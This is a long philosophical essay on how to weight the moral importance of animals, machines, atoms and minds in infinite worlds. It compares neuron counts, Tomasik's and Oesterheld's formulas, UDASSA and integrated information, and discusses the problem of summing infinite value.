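For animals, one popular shortcut is to weight welfare by the number of neurons. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested this in a book draft as "a very rough heuristic", and the blogger Scott Alexander used it to compare cows with chickens. Both of them, like others who use neuron counts, treat the count as a stand-in for something harder to measure.

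Shriver illustrates the method with a choice between raising the welfare of 10 humans by two points each and doing the same for 5,000 chickens. Since a human has 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, a point of chicken welfare counts for 0.002564 of a human point. The humans gain 20 points and the chickens gain $5{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.002564 = 25.64$, so by this method we should help the chickens. (Shriver's report gives half this figure, 12.82, and mistakenly favours the humans.) The humans would take priority only if each counted for more than 500 chickens.

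Some choices are much less sensitive to the weights. Alexander estimates that a cow provides 405,000 calories of beef and a chicken 3,000 calories of meat, so it takes 135 chickens to replace one cow. If we compare only the weights of the animals killed, beef is better unless a cow counts for more than 135 chickens. Alexander estimates, based on ruminants the size of a cow, that a cow has about six times as many cortical neurons as a chicken. That estimate could be far too low and beef would still be the better choice.

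Neuron counts appeal mainly because they roughly match common opinion. Humans have more neurons than chimpanzees, which have more than dogs, chickens and fruit flies, in that order. But elephants have three times as many as humans, and matching common opinion isn't strong evidence anyway, as the example of cuteness shows.

Supporters therefore need a reason why extra neurons should make a being's welfare count for more. Perhaps more neurons mean more intelligence. Shriver replies that the number of neurons is an imprecise guide to a brain's processing power, which also depends on how fast the neurons fire, how they connect and how closely they are packed. Larger bodies need more neurons for sensing and moving. Bees have small brains but sophisticated abilities. Even if neuron counts did measure intelligence, it isn't clear that pain matters more in a more intelligent animal.

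Another possibility is that more neurons make feelings more intense. Some studies have found that people who are more sensitive to pain have a thicker cortex in certain areas, but chronic pain usually goes with a smaller volume in areas associated with pain. In 2013, Wager and colleagues trained an algorithm to recognise physical pain from brain scans with over 90% accuracy. It had to use decreases in activity in some areas as well as increases in others, which suggests that pain depends on a pattern of activity and not simply on how many neurons are active. However, these studies compare humans with one another, so they can't rule out an effect of the much larger differences between species.

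Neurons might also matter because a brain needs a certain number of them for abilities such as planning or self-awareness. Shriver asks why, if the abilities are what matter, we should count neurons instead of looking for the abilities directly. This objection is convincing for animals whose behaviour we can test, but a neuron count may still give some guidance for species that nobody has studied closely.

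Tomasik has suggested that pain in a small brain might even count for more than pain in a large one. Suppose an injury activates 2,000 of an insect's 10,000 neurons and 860 million of a person's 86 billion. If the number of active neurons matters, the person's pain counts 430,000 times as much as the insect's. If the proportion of active neurons matters instead, the insect's pain counts 20 times as much as the person's, because the injury activates 20% of the insect's neurons and 1% of the person's.

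Rethink Priorities recommends using neuron counts only as part of a combined score that also covers abilities relevant to welfare. Shriver thinks that using neuron counts alone would be better than ignoring animals but would probably favour humans too much. In a discussion of *Is RP's Moral Weights Project Too Animal Friendly?*, a member of the project explains that its welfare estimates compare how intense an animal's good and bad feelings can be with how intense a human's can be. On these estimates, many farmed animals can probably feel pain that isn't much less intense than the worst human pain. We would still have to decide how much weight to give each part of a combined score, and our judgements about chickens aren't firm enough to settle that.

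### Which formal criteria favour large brains

Brain size affects the result under every formal criterion, although none of them counts neurons. Weighting interpretations by simplicity favours small brains, unless the value of a computation rises extremely fast with its complexity.

Oesterheld's formula gives a bee and a person the same total weight when each is treated as a single structure, but it also counts all the smaller structures inside them. Adding ten cells multiplies the number of smaller structures by 1,024. The formula therefore gives more weight to large brains than to small ones, but also more to boulders than to brains, unless nearly all the extra structures are indifferent to what happens.

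UDASSA probably favours small brains. If the shortest program first finds a species and then picks out one member by number, that number takes about 33 bits for one of eight billion people and about 54 for one of 20 quadrillion ants. The 21 extra bits divide each ant's weight by about two million, which is roughly the number of ants per person. If everything else were equal, all ants together would therefore have about as much weight as all people together. But an ant's experience, if it has any, is presumably simpler and takes fewer bits to decode, and each bit saved doubles every ant's weight.

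$\Phi$ tends to be higher in large brains, but only if they have the right wiring. An elephant's extra neurons would add little to it if they were wired like the cerebellum.

### Six systems under four criteria

The next table applies the four criteria to six systems. Entries marked "argued" are views the named author defends, sometimes about a slightly different system. Entries marked "inferred" are drawn from the criterion together with assumptions of the kind discussed below the table. None of the entries is computed, because nobody has been able to compute any of the four quantities for a real brain or machine.

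| System | Weighted interpretations | Inferred preferences | Location weight | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake adult | A person, perhaps outweighed by simpler computations (argued: Tomasik) | Many goals, if the imagined chooser makes mistakes (inferred) | Far more than a chance pattern in water (argued: Finney) | High (argued: Tononi) |
| Person in dreamless sleep | Less than when awake (inferred) | Almost the same as when awake (inferred) | None, if there is no experience (inferred) | Low (inferred from PCI) |
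| Bee | Some, as for many animals (argued: Tomasik) | A few simple goals (inferred) | Possibly more than the adult (inferred) | Above zero, but well below the adult (inferred) |
| Laptop running a spreadsheet | Very little (inferred) | Weak goals, like a hammer's (inferred) | None, unless some of its states are experiences (inferred) | Depends on the chips, not on what they simulate (argued: Findlay and colleagues) |
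| Language model | More than the spreadsheet (inferred) | Goals about text or its users (inferred) | Depends on which states are experiences (inferred) | About the same as a spreadsheet on the same chips (inferred) |
| Rock | A trace of every mind (argued: Tomasik) | Indifferent, or content to stay as it is (inferred) | Almost nothing towards a human mind (argued for water: Finney) | Unclear (inferred) |

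Most of the criteria don't exclude a rock on their own, though it should be the easiest case. Tomasik argues on Reducing Suffering that mental descriptions help us predict what a dog will do but are useless for a wall. If we know that a dog's brain contains thirst signals, we can predict that the dog will look for its water bowl. Interpreting a wall's molecules as the same brain doesn't help us predict where any molecule will go next. This is a good reason to ignore that interpretation. But some very simple computations do describe a rock, and the argument doesn't exclude them, so we have to choose to give them almost no value.

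The other criteria also depend on choices that we can adjust until they give the right answer about the rock. With Oesterheld's formula, we can choose a prior that makes most structures indifferent. With UDASSA, we choose which strings count as experiences and can exclude those that describe rocks. For $\Phi$, we have to choose the rock's units and their possible states. Its atoms affect their neighbours in all directions, somewhat like the gates in Aaronson's grid, so it isn't obvious that every reasonable choice would give a low value. If we made these choices because we already knew that rocks don't matter, the right answer about rocks is no evidence for the criterion.

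Most of us think that someone in dreamless sleep feels nothing, and also that it would be wrong to harm them. The criteria divide between these two judgements. $\Phi$ and UDASSA address the first. Oesterheld's preference formula fits the second, because a brain's structure changes little overnight and still indicates what the person wants. His hedonic formula is harder to defend here, because it would still classify Anna as unhappy while she sleeps, since the traces that made her unhappy about the environment are still in her brain.

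The verdicts on the bee differ mainly because UDASSA gives simpler experiences more weight and $\Phi$ doesn't. We can't use the bee to decide between them, because our opinions about bees are too uncertain. A mouse might be a better test, since most people are fairly sure that it can suffer and that its suffering doesn't matter vastly more than a person's. If UDASSA gave the mouse vastly more weight than a person, that would count against using UDASSA's weights alone.

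The verdict on the two machines depends on which level of description matters. Campero and colleagues sort objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical organisation. A spreadsheet and a language model have different inputs, outputs and algorithms, but both can run on the same laptop. $\Phi$ depends only on physical organisation, so it should be similar for both programs, whereas Tomasik's formula could give them very different values.

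A criterion is also most likely to copy a human bias when it is applied to the language model. A model trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, so a classifier trained on what people say about their feelings might rate the language model close to a human and the bee at zero. If the classifier were trained on how animals protect their injuries, it would probably rank the bee above the language model.

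## Very small systems and very small worlds

A rock is a hard case partly because its simplest processes have too few states for a criterion to separate natural labellings sharply from contrived ones. Suppose we label each of the four one-minute states of Putnam's rock A or B. There are 16 ways to do this, and six of them follow the table of some two-state automaton. For example, A, B, B, B follows the table "go to B and stay there". A, A, B, B follows no table, because A leads first to A and then to B. Tomasik's simplicity weight should penalise contrived labellings, but we can write out any of the 16 in four bits, so the most contrived labelling weighs at most about 16 times less than the most natural one. In a computer memory with 1,000 cells, the factor could be $2^{1000}$.

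Changing the reference machine can easily reverse a difference of four bits, and it can also reorder larger objects. A five-by-five board of cells takes at most 25 bits to describe, plus a fixed overhead. We can build any one of the 33.5 million possible boards into the machine, so that a one-bit program prints it. The new machine would probably differ from the old one by less than a hundred bits, within the tolerance Kolmogorov considered reasonable. A hundred bits would hardly change the length of a brain's full description if that takes billions of bits, but they are four times the board's 25 bits.

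Leuenberger's comparison of brains and computers also fails for very small systems. Finding a mind in the universe takes thousands of bits however simple its experience is, so for an animal with very few neurons, the shortest program just prints the experience. Leuenberger got his odds by comparing a program that derives the experience from the brain with one that derives it from the computer, so the odds don't apply when the shortest program does neither.

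He adds that, given only the animal's experience, it wouldn't be rational to believe in a vast universe with a mind somewhere inside it. We could restore the comparison by counting only programs that compute our universe. But that would assume our universe exists, and the method was supposed to show what is rational to believe given the experience alone.

### Luck and pursuit

Small worlds also make it hard to distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that satisfies it by chance. Suppose a world contains one sensor, which reads "cold" or "warm", and one heater, which is on or off. There are four fixed rules for the heater: always on, always off, on when cold, and on when warm. If we wire the parts at random, we get a thermostat a quarter of the time. If the sensor instead has 100 readings, there are $2^{100}$ rules, and only 99 of them turn the heater on below some temperature and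 off above it. Random wiring would produce one of those about once in $10^{28}$ attempts. A working thermostat is therefore weak evidence of a purpose in the first world and overwhelming evidence in the second.

Oesterheld's formula makes this limit exact. If a structure has $n$ cells, each on or off, a random choice produces it with probability $2^{-n}$. The structure can therefore favor a goal over indifference by a factor of at most $2^n$, which was four in the two-cell example. Each cell adds at most one bit of evidence, so the result for a very small structure depends almost entirely on the prior.

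A single cell shows how the trivial agents that worry Oesterheld could dominate the comparison between histories. Suppose the goal "as many live cells as possible" takes 20 bits more to describe than indifference does. A live cell supplies one bit of evidence for this goal, which gives it a weight of about $2^{-19}$, or two in a million. A dead cell gives the same weight to "as many dead cells as possible". Let the utility of each goal be the fraction of cells that are in the desired state, and suppose a fraction $x$ of $N$ cells is always alive. At each step, the single cells then contribute

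$$N \cdot 2^{-19}\left(x^2 + (1-x)^2\right)$$

The total is largest when every cell is alive or every cell is dead. In the Game of Life, a fully live board without edges dies at the next step, because every cell has eight live neighbours. Unless the contributions of larger structures change the ranking, the best lasting outcome is therefore an empty board.

Watching a system over time gives more evidence than a single snapshot, but we still have to choose the right behaviour to look for. Reducing Suffering contrasts the falling ball that "reinforces" its own falling with a joke version, in which the ball hits the floor after five seconds and stays there. We define its activity as "falling during the first five seconds or lying on the floor afterwards", and count more time on the floor as more of that activity. The "or" makes this definition more complex, so a simplicity weight penalises it,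 though perhaps by only a few dozen bits.

A stricter definition of reinforcement would require the system to change its behaviour because of the results. A ball falls the same way whether we reward or punish it for falling, and a thermostat doesn't adapt if we rewire its heater. But a simple reinforcement-learning program with two actions comes to prefer whichever one brings more reward, and switches if we swap the rewards. We would still need several swaps to rule out luck. A program that chose at random after each swap would be right ten times in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. A world of two cells has only four starting states, so it can't provide ten different trials.

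### Toy minds

Passing such a test might be enough for some moral weight. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) argues that present-day learning programs have "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance". Tomasik thinks sentience comes in degrees and that these programs carry out a simplified version of something that matters to an animal's welfare. The brain's dopamine system, for example, closely follows one of the standard learning rules.

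Tomasik also describes toy programs that meet popular criteria for consciousness. One stores a variable called "mood" and chooses "smile" if the mood is happy and "cry" if it is sad, so in a crude sense it reflects on its own emotions. Another controls a robot that senses light, temperature and its own energy level. The robot compares the reward from each with the usual level and broadcasts the most unusual one to the rest of its program. It then adjusts its behaviour and stores the event in memory, so it can report it later. This process matches the rough outline of global workspace theory. He thinks the robot is marginally sentient but expects most people to disagree.

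He compares these cases to Campbell's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. His remedy is to apply many tests at once. A robot programmed only to touch a spot of dye on its face passes the mirror test for self-awareness, but it will fail most other tests. Using many tests would therefore lower a toy's score, though not necessarily to zero.

Many theories of consciousness face a similar difficulty because they imply that networks of fewer than ten neurons are conscious. Michael Herzog and his colleagues named this the *small network argument* in 2007. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, expect any good theory to deal with it. Proponents of integrated information theory accept the implication. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* lists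 a photodiode, a thermostat and an isolated proton among the things that can count as conscious under the theory. In a simulation described in *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, three neurons had a Φ above zero over a wide range of connection strengths. Chalmers, who isn't committed to that theory, suggested in 1996 that a thermostat might have experiences. He added that if it does, there is probably experience wherever one thing affects another.

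### The break-even point

A single thermostat with a trace of experience would hardly matter, but there are far more atoms than people. In Reducing Suffering's *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, Tomasik gives rough numbers, which we can use to calculate how little each thing must count for if people are to matter more in total. For hydrogen atoms, the limit is

$$\frac{10^{10}\ \text{people}}{10^{80}\ \text{atoms}} = 10^{-70} \approx 2^{-233}$$

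| Kind | Number | People matter more if each counts for less than | Discount in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects on Earth | $10^{19}$ | $10^{-9}$ of a person | 30 |
| Bacteria on Earth | $10^{30}$ | $10^{-20}$ of a person | 66 |
| Hydrogen atoms in the observable universe | $10^{80}$ | $10^{-70}$ of a person | 233 |

The last figure depends on what we count. Atoms change much faster than brains. If an atom went through $10^{15}$ rounds of activity during one human thought, and each round counted separately, the discount would have to be about 50 bits larger. But Tomasik compares atoms everywhere with people on Earth alone. If $10^{18}$ other planets had ten billion people each, a discount of 173 bits would be enough. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that particles are waves in fields that fill all of space. If so, it isn't clear that there are $10^{80}$ separate things to count.

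It is also unclear whether an atom's life would be good or bad. Two electrons repel each other, which looks a little like avoidance, while a proton and an electron attract each other. Tomasik doesn't know whether attraction is better than repulsion, or whether any force at all means that a particle is dissatisfied. If each atom were equally likely to be well off or badly off, independently of the others, most of their welfare would cancel out. The net amount would typically be about $\sqrt{10^{80}} = 10^{40}$ atoms' worth, and a discount of 100 bits would be enough. But Tomasik warns against assuming that everything cancels, because further thought might reveal an imbalance. If the badly off outnumbered the well off by just one atom in a million, the discount would have to be 213 bits.

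The formal criteria don't supply a discount this large, and Tomasik's weighted sum requires an even larger one. In the earlier example, the two-state automaton in a brain had $2^{980}$ times the weight of the person. If the automaton had a similar weight in every atom, its value would have to be about 1,213 bits lower than the person's. Under Oesterheld's formula, atoms would have to be almost completely indifferent. The simplicity prior does give very little weight to an atom's goals about itself, because specifying a particular atom takes about 266 bits. But the goal "as many live cells as possible" doesn't refer to any particular cell, and its weight of $2^{-19}$ is far above the limit.

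Someone who thinks consciousness is all or nothing can't avoid the conclusion that atoms matter more in total than people just by calling conscious atoms improbable. If a conscious atom would count for a billionth of a person, the probability that atoms are conscious must be below $10^{-61}$ for people to matter more, and nobody could justify so small a number. Tomasik accepts that physics may matter more in total than people, but he doesn't think such calculations prove it, because the answer can depend on whether we measure value in people or in atoms. Suppose we are evenly split between the view that an atom counts for $10^{-60}$ of a person and the view that it counts for $10^{-90}$. If we fix a person's value at 1, an atom is worth $5 \times 10^{-61}$ on average, and atoms matter more in total. But people matter more if we fix an atom's value at 1, because a person is then worth $5 \times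 10^{89}$ atoms on average.

The discount might also have to be much larger in the long run. According to Reducing Suffering, computation by intelligent beings could last at most about $10^{200}$ years, while the energy of empty space might go on fluctuating for $10^{10^{10^{56}}}$ years before a new Big Bang. If those fluctuations had any weight we could plausibly name, they would outweigh every mind that ever lived. However, Carroll and others argued in 2014 that such fluctuations don't occur in space that has settled into a stationary state.

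### What the responses cost

Tomasik was sceptical at first but now accepts that suffering in physics may be enormously important. One of his arguments compares a hand that jerks back from a hot stove with two protons that repel each other. At the most abstract level, both follow the rule "if a certain condition holds, withdraw". He grants that the reflex is vastly more complex and that many people wouldn't care about the reflex by itself. But he asks whether, if the reflex matters more once it affects the rest of the brain, a repulsion should also matter more when it disturbs many neighbouring particles and leaves lasting traces.

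The comparison seems weak, because a rule this short can describe almost anything, much as "reinforcement" can describe a falling ball. Tomasik also appeals to feeling, saying he has a little sympathy for a water droplet when he thinks of himself as another collection of molecules that responds to its surroundings.

Accepting the result would make the suffering of people and animals almost irrelevant to the total, and we still wouldn't know what to do instead. Tomasik wonders whether dense stars contain less suffering than diffuse ones, but admits that the question seems almost absurd at present. If sentience were proportional to energy, nobody could change how much of it exists, because energy is conserved. He finds this implausible in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014). A stick of butter contains enough energy to power a person for five to ten hours, but there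 seems to be more sentience when a living person uses that energy than when the butter lies beside someone who has just died.

A complexity threshold would give atoms a moral weight of exactly zero. Tomasik considers requiring neurons, but this would exclude every digital mind as well as sponges, and he thinks neurons are just one way to transmit information. He also considers requiring that a system could in principle run any program, but he doubts that feelings depend on such a technical property. *Consciousness in the Brain*, a review of current theories, reports no established minimum for the number of neurons, brain size or computational complexity. According to *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?*, Doerig and colleagues regard adding a minimum size to a theory that doesn't predict one as arbitrary "curve-fitting".

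Tomasik also objects that a sharp threshold implies that at some point in evolution, two completely unconscious parents had a child who grew up to be conscious. A defender could reply that water turns to steam at a definite temperature, and that a small change in a brain might have a similarly large effect. Tomasik answers that nobody has found such a jump between any species and slightly simpler ones. Even a correct threshold would exclude only what falls below it, so if insects were above it, their moral weight would still have to be discounted by 30 bits for people to matter more.

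Independent evidence would make a threshold less arbitrary. In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Magnus Vinding points to people with genetic conditions who seem to feel no pain or suffering. Their brains contain countless particles, chemical signals and kinds of information processing, so these can't be enough to produce suffering. This is good evidence that a person's suffering requires specialized mechanisms. But Tomasik allows for minds within minds, so on his view a person who feels no pain could still contain parts that are badly off.

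Vinding has another argument that avoids this problem. He argues that we don't need to be agnostic about whether electrons want to go to a Taylor Swift concert to share it on Instagram, because we know that such a desire takes advanced cognitive abilities. Suffering is a much broader kind of experience, but in animals it also depends on specific genes and complex neural structures, and he suspects that we underestimate how complex they are. This is a good reason to think suffering in atoms very unlikely, but it doesn't justify a probability as low as the calculation requires.

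Instead of a threshold, we could let value rise very steeply with complexity. Tomasik rejects sudden jumps but allows for steep slopes, and he cares much more about insects than about plants or bacteria. It is difficult, however, to discount atoms without also discounting animals. If we use the neuron-count formula, $(N/86\ \text{billion})^a$, and count an atom as one neuron, $a$ must be about 6.4 to bring an atom's weight down to $10^{-70}$. A chicken then has a weight of about $2.5 \times 10^{-17}$, so about 40 million billion chickens equal one person. If an atom counts for only $10^{-14}$ of a neuron, $a$ can be as low as 2.8, but one person still equals about 19 million chickens.

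If the number of things falls steadily with size and the value of each rises steadily, the total value at each size either keeps rising with size or keeps falling, so the largest or the smallest things account for most of the value. Animals and people matter most only if value rises very quickly between atoms and animals and much more slowly after that. Such a curve is a blurred threshold, and we need a reason to put the steep part where we do.

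The remaining option is to stop adding all suffering together. Vinding mentions a *lexical* view, on which no amount of slight discomfort in electrons or bacteria could be worse than a single instance of extreme suffering. But this rule protects only extreme suffering, so slight discomfort in enough atoms could still outweigh a million ordinary toothaches. The rule also creates a threshold of intensity. If we arrange pains from the slightest discomfort to torture in steps too small to notice, then at some step one instance of the worse pain must outweigh any number of instances of the slightly milder one.

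We could also give each concern a fixed share of our resources, as Tomasik proposes in practice. Reducing Suffering's example gives 10% to higher animals and other clear cases, 25% to insects and other creatures whose sentience is more doubtful, 40% to digital minds in the far future, and 25% to the most speculative questions, including fundamental physics. If he followed the total, nearly everything would go to physics. Fixed shares prevent this, but they would be the same whether there were $10^{8}$ atoms or $10^{80}$, so the number of atoms would no longer affect how much help anyone gets.

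## Very large and infinite worlds

If each atom had even a tiny moral weight, atoms could together outweigh people in the observable universe because there are so many of them. If the world is infinite in space or time, even the smallest weights can add up to an infinite total, and we may no longer be able to rank outcomes by their totals.

Oesterheld acknowledges that his sum over all structures and times can diverge, meaning it grows without limit or never settles on a value. A structure with a welfare of 3/4 at every step of an endless history contributes 3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 and so on, which is infinite. A structure with a welfare of 1/4 at every step also contributes an infinite amount, so the totals don't show that the first is better off.

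The problem also affects people who think the world is probably finite. *On infinite ethics*, an essay about ranking infinite worlds, gives the example of a barely conscious, slightly happy lizard that floats in space forever. If we simply multiply value by probability, a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating the lizard is worth more than a guaranteed utopia that lasts for trillions of years. Under Oesterheld's formula, a rock that lasts forever and is "content" to stay as it is could replace the lizard in this example.

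### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose infinitely many people have a welfare of 2 and infinitely many have a welfare of −1. As *On infinite ethics* points out, the total depends on the order in which we add these values.

| Repeating order | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −1 | 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, … | Never settles |
| 2, −1 | 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, … | Rises without limit |
| 2, −1, −1, −1 | 2, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −1, −2, … | Falls without limit |

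Even a sum that converges can have this problem. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … comes to about 0.69. Its positive terms alone add up to infinity and its negative terms to minus infinity, so it converges only because they keep cancelling. By the Riemann series theorem, which Oesterheld cites, we can reorder such a series to reach any total we like. To reach 2, we add positive terms until we pass it (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/15 ≈ 2.02), subtract 1/2, add positive terms until we pass 2 again, subtract 1/4, and so on. The terms keep shrinking, so the running total closes in on 2.

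If all utilities are restricted to the interval from 0 to 1, no term is negative, so the total doesn't depend on the order in which they are added. But the total is still infinite in almost any unending history where somebody keeps getting what they want.

The order of counting can have moral consequences. *On infinite ethics* contrasts two worlds in which infinitely many people live forever. In the "zone of suffering", everyone starts out happy (+1), but person 1 becomes permanently sad (−1) on day 1, person 2 on day 2, and so on. In the "zone of happiness", everyone starts out sad and becomes permanently happy one by one. On any given day in the zone of suffering, only finitely many people are sad, but each person is happy for finitely many days and then sad forever.

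Oesterheld's formula adds up all the structures at one step before moving to the next. If we treat each person as one structure with these values, the zone of suffering scores plus infinity every day, and the zone of happiness scores minus infinity. Adding up each person's whole life first reverses the ranking. The essay's author would rather live in the zone of happiness, and it is hard to disagree.

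### Comparing histories term by term

Oesterheld suggests subtracting before adding. Let $W_{R,i}(h)$ be the welfare of whatever structure occupies region $R$ at step $i$ of history $h$. Then $h$ is better than another history $h'$ if

$$\sum_i \sum_R \left[W_{R,i}(h) - W_{R,i}(h')\right] > 0$$

Suppose two unending histories differ only in that one structure is better off by 1/2 at each of ten steps in $h$. Both totals are infinite, but the step-by-step differences add up to 5, so $h$ is better by 5.

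Most comparisons are harder than this, because the utility functions apply to whole histories. If infinitely many structures want someone to keep a certain promise, breaking it changes infinitely many terms, and the sum of the differences can diverge. Oesterheld says that such histories are arguably incomparable, or that we may call them approximately equally good. If they are roughly equal, a large enough improvement to one should make it better than the other, whereas incomparable histories can stay incomparable even after that improvement.

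The method also depends on matching each region in one world with the same region in the other. Suppose every fourth person in an endless line is happy in one world, and every second person is happy in another, including everyone who is happy in the first. If we match each person with themselves, the second world is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody. But both worlds contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many others, so we could instead pair each person in one world with someone equally happy in the other. We therefore can't accept both that helping infinitely many people without harming anyone is an improvement and that it makes no difference who the happy people are. Oesterheld's comparison implies that it does make a difference who they are.

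Vallentyne and Kagan proposed in 1997 to compare the value two worlds contain inside a region that expands evenly from any starting point. If one world's total eventually stays higher by more than some fixed amount, that world is better. This requires locations with a natural order. A Game of Life board has one, but Oesterheld's definition allows any countable set of cells, even if they don't form a grid. The proposal also makes the ranking depend on how far apart things are. *On infinite ethics* describes an endless line of planets, each with its own utopia. Pulling them all an inch closer together puts more happiness inside any large region, so under the proposal this would justify adding any finite number of dystopias, although nobody on the planets would be better off.

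### One preference in many regions

Oesterheld's sum can also count the same preference many times, even in a finite world, because it counts overlapping regions separately. He doesn't calculate how often this happens, but we can work it out for a simple case.

Suppose a world has $n$ cells, each on or off, and an agent fills $k$ of them with the pattern $a$. A larger region contains the agent and $m$ other cells, which have the pattern $r$. Assume that these other cells are neutral, meaning that no goal on our list concerns them, and that the imagined chooser therefore fills them by tossing coins. Any particular pattern $r$ then has a probability of $2^{-m}$ whatever the goal is, and this factor cancels in Bayes' theorem:

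$$P(u \mid a, r) = \frac{P(a \mid u)\,2^{-m}\,P(u)}{\sum_v P(a \mid v)\,2^{-m}\,P(v)} = P(u \mid a)$$

The larger region therefore has the same preferences as the agent. A region that contains the agent can include or exclude each of the $n-k$ other cells, so there are $2^{n-k}$ such regions, and the agent's preferences appear in the sum $2^{n-k}$ times.

Every neutral cell we add to the world doubles the agent's contribution. In an infinite world, infinitely many finite regions contain the agent, so it contributes an infinite amount in a single step unless its welfare is zero. This also undermines the term-by-term comparison, because helping one agent slightly for one step changes infinitely many terms. Helping one agent and harming another produces infinitely many gains and losses, and whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on the order in which we add them.

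This favours smaller agents. In the same world, the sum counts an agent of 100 cells $2^{900}$ (about $10^{271}$) times as often as an agent of 1,000 cells. But this assumes that a region reveals an agent's preference only if it contains all the agent's cells. Choosing a region at random amounts to tossing a coin for each cell, so about one region in 1,000 contains all of a ten-cell agent, while almost every region contains about 500 cells of the 1,000-cell agent. If any 400 of its cells are enough to reveal the larger agent's preference, almost every region reveals it, and the sum counts that agent about 1,000 times as often as the ten-cell one. The formula thus favours agents that are either very small or very redundant.

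Other agents in the region change the result, because the posteriors for each region add up to 1. Suppose agents A and B have equally simple goals. A's pattern supplies 20 bits of evidence for A's goal, and B's pattern supplies 30 bits for B's. In a region that contains both, A's goal gets about a thousandth of the weight of B's. Suppose our list also includes the goal of satisfying both agents, which takes 15 bits more to describe than B's goal. Compared with B's goal, the joint goal loses 15 bits in the prior but gains A's 20 bits of evidence, so it outweighs B's goal by 32 to 1. The formula then treats the pair as a single agent with a compromise goal.

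Empty space also counts as evidence, because dead cells support the goal "as many dead cells as possible". A region with one agent and hundreds of dead cells may therefore look like the work of a slightly careless chooser who wanted dead cells.

### Ways to count each agent once

Dividing the total by the number of regions, $2^n$, removes the effect of neutral space in a finite world, but small agents keep their advantage. Counting only connected regions slows the growth. If a ten-cell agent sits in the middle of a line of 1,010 cells, a connected region containing it can start at any of 501 places and end at any of 501, so 251,001 regions contain the agent instead of $2^{1000}$. On an infinite line, infinitely many connected regions still contain the agent.

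We could also subtract from each region's welfare whatever its parts already account for. In a world of two cells, we would count the welfare of each cell, then add the welfare of the pair minus the sum of the two cells' welfare. The total is the welfare of the pair. The terms cancel in the same way in larger worlds, leaving only the welfare of the whole world as a single structure, so all the agents in it would have to share one set of posteriors.

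Garrett (2011), in *The Observer Class Hypothesis*, addresses a similar overcounting problem. He assumes that everything that exists is information, and argues that observers are by far its most common form. Given $N$ pieces of information, there are $2^N$ possible observers, one for each subset an observer could have absorbed. He counts each piece of information only once, however many ways there are to express it, and treats random strings as expressing nothing. Under this rule, an agent and the same agent padded with random cells would count as one structure. We would still need an exact test of whether two regions contain the same information, and a loose test might also count two people with identical brains as one.

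Another repair is to weight each region at each time by the universal prior. Padding an agent with a random selection of cells takes extra bits, so padded regions get much less weight. The weights add up to at most 1, so if welfare is bounded, the total is finite and doesn't depend on the order of addition. UDASSA weights moments of experience in much the same way.

### Sharing a fixed total

Suppose a program computes the world, lists the $N$ similar minds in it and picks one by its number. The number takes $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 33 bits for $10^{10}$ minds. This multiplies each mind's weight by

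$$2^{-\log_2 N} = \frac{1}{N}$$

so the minds together have the same weight however many there are.

If the list is infinite, the weights have to be unequal. One standard code uses one bit for the first mind, three bits for each of the next two, five bits for each of the next four, and so on. These groups have total weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The sum converges because almost every mind gets almost no weight, and all the minds after about the first million together share less than a millionth of the total.

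*Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* presents a theorem about a similar rule, which discounts the welfare of later generations. If each generation's welfare has a fixed limit, the rule leads to a "dictatorship of the present", in which changes to welfare after a certain time make no difference to the ranking. Location weights have the same effect. For example, if welfare lies between 0 and 1 and one world is better than another by 0.001 under the code above, nothing that happens to anyone after the first 2,047 people could reverse that ranking. By another theorem in the same work, a ranking that meets some other plausible conditions can avoid the dictatorship only by adding a term for changes that go on forever, and this term is unaffected by changes to only finitely many people.

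If people in a finite world share a fixed total of moral weight, adding happy people may add no value. When everyone has an equally good life, doubling the population halves each person's weight and leaves total value unchanged. The rule then works like average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare. Adding ten people with a welfare of 4 to ten people with a welfare of 8 counts as making things worse, because the average falls to 6, even though all the new lives are good. The rule also favors adding ten people at −4 to ten people at −8, because the average rises to −6, even though all the new lives are bad. These seem to be serious drawbacks, even if the rule keeps the total finite.

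However, these results depend on how the program finds a mind. Leuenberger's program first recognises minds and then selects one of them by number, which still takes about $\log_2 N$ bits. A program that searches for a feature only one person has doesn't need a number. A program could also specify a place and time without recognising any minds, and the number of bits needed would then depend on the number $P$ of places and times in the world.

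| How the program finds a mind | Bits | If the population doubles | If added empty space doubles $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its number in a list of minds | $\log_2 N$, plus a test for minds | Total weight stays the same | Total weight stays the same |
| By its place and time | $\log_2 P$ | Total weight doubles | Total weight halves |
| By a unique feature | Length of the description | Existing minds keep their weights, if the feature stays unique | Total weight stays the same |

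The universal prior adds up the contributions of all such programs. Suppose specifying a place and time takes 300 bits, and a test for minds takes 200. With ten billion people, the programs that use a list contribute a total weight of $2^{-200}$, and the programs that use places contribute about $2^{-267}$. Another ten billion equally happy people would double only the second amount, raising the total by less than one part in $10^{20}$. New people would begin to count almost fully only after the population passed $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

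If the test for minds took 280 bits instead of 200, places would already contribute most of the weight, and doubling the population would nearly double the total. The test might be short because, as Leuenberger notes, it could reuse parts of the instructions for decoding a mind. But it is hard to believe that the value of ten billion happy lives depends on whether a program needs 200 bits or 280 to recognise a mind.

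### The many-worlds objection

*Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney, 2005), a message to the mailing list where Dai proposed UDASSA, identifies minds by their location. Following a proposal of Dai's, Finney weights an observer-moment by multiplying its universe's weight by the fraction of that universe's resources the observer-moment uses. He infers that our universe shouldn't be much bigger than it needs to be for human beings to exist.

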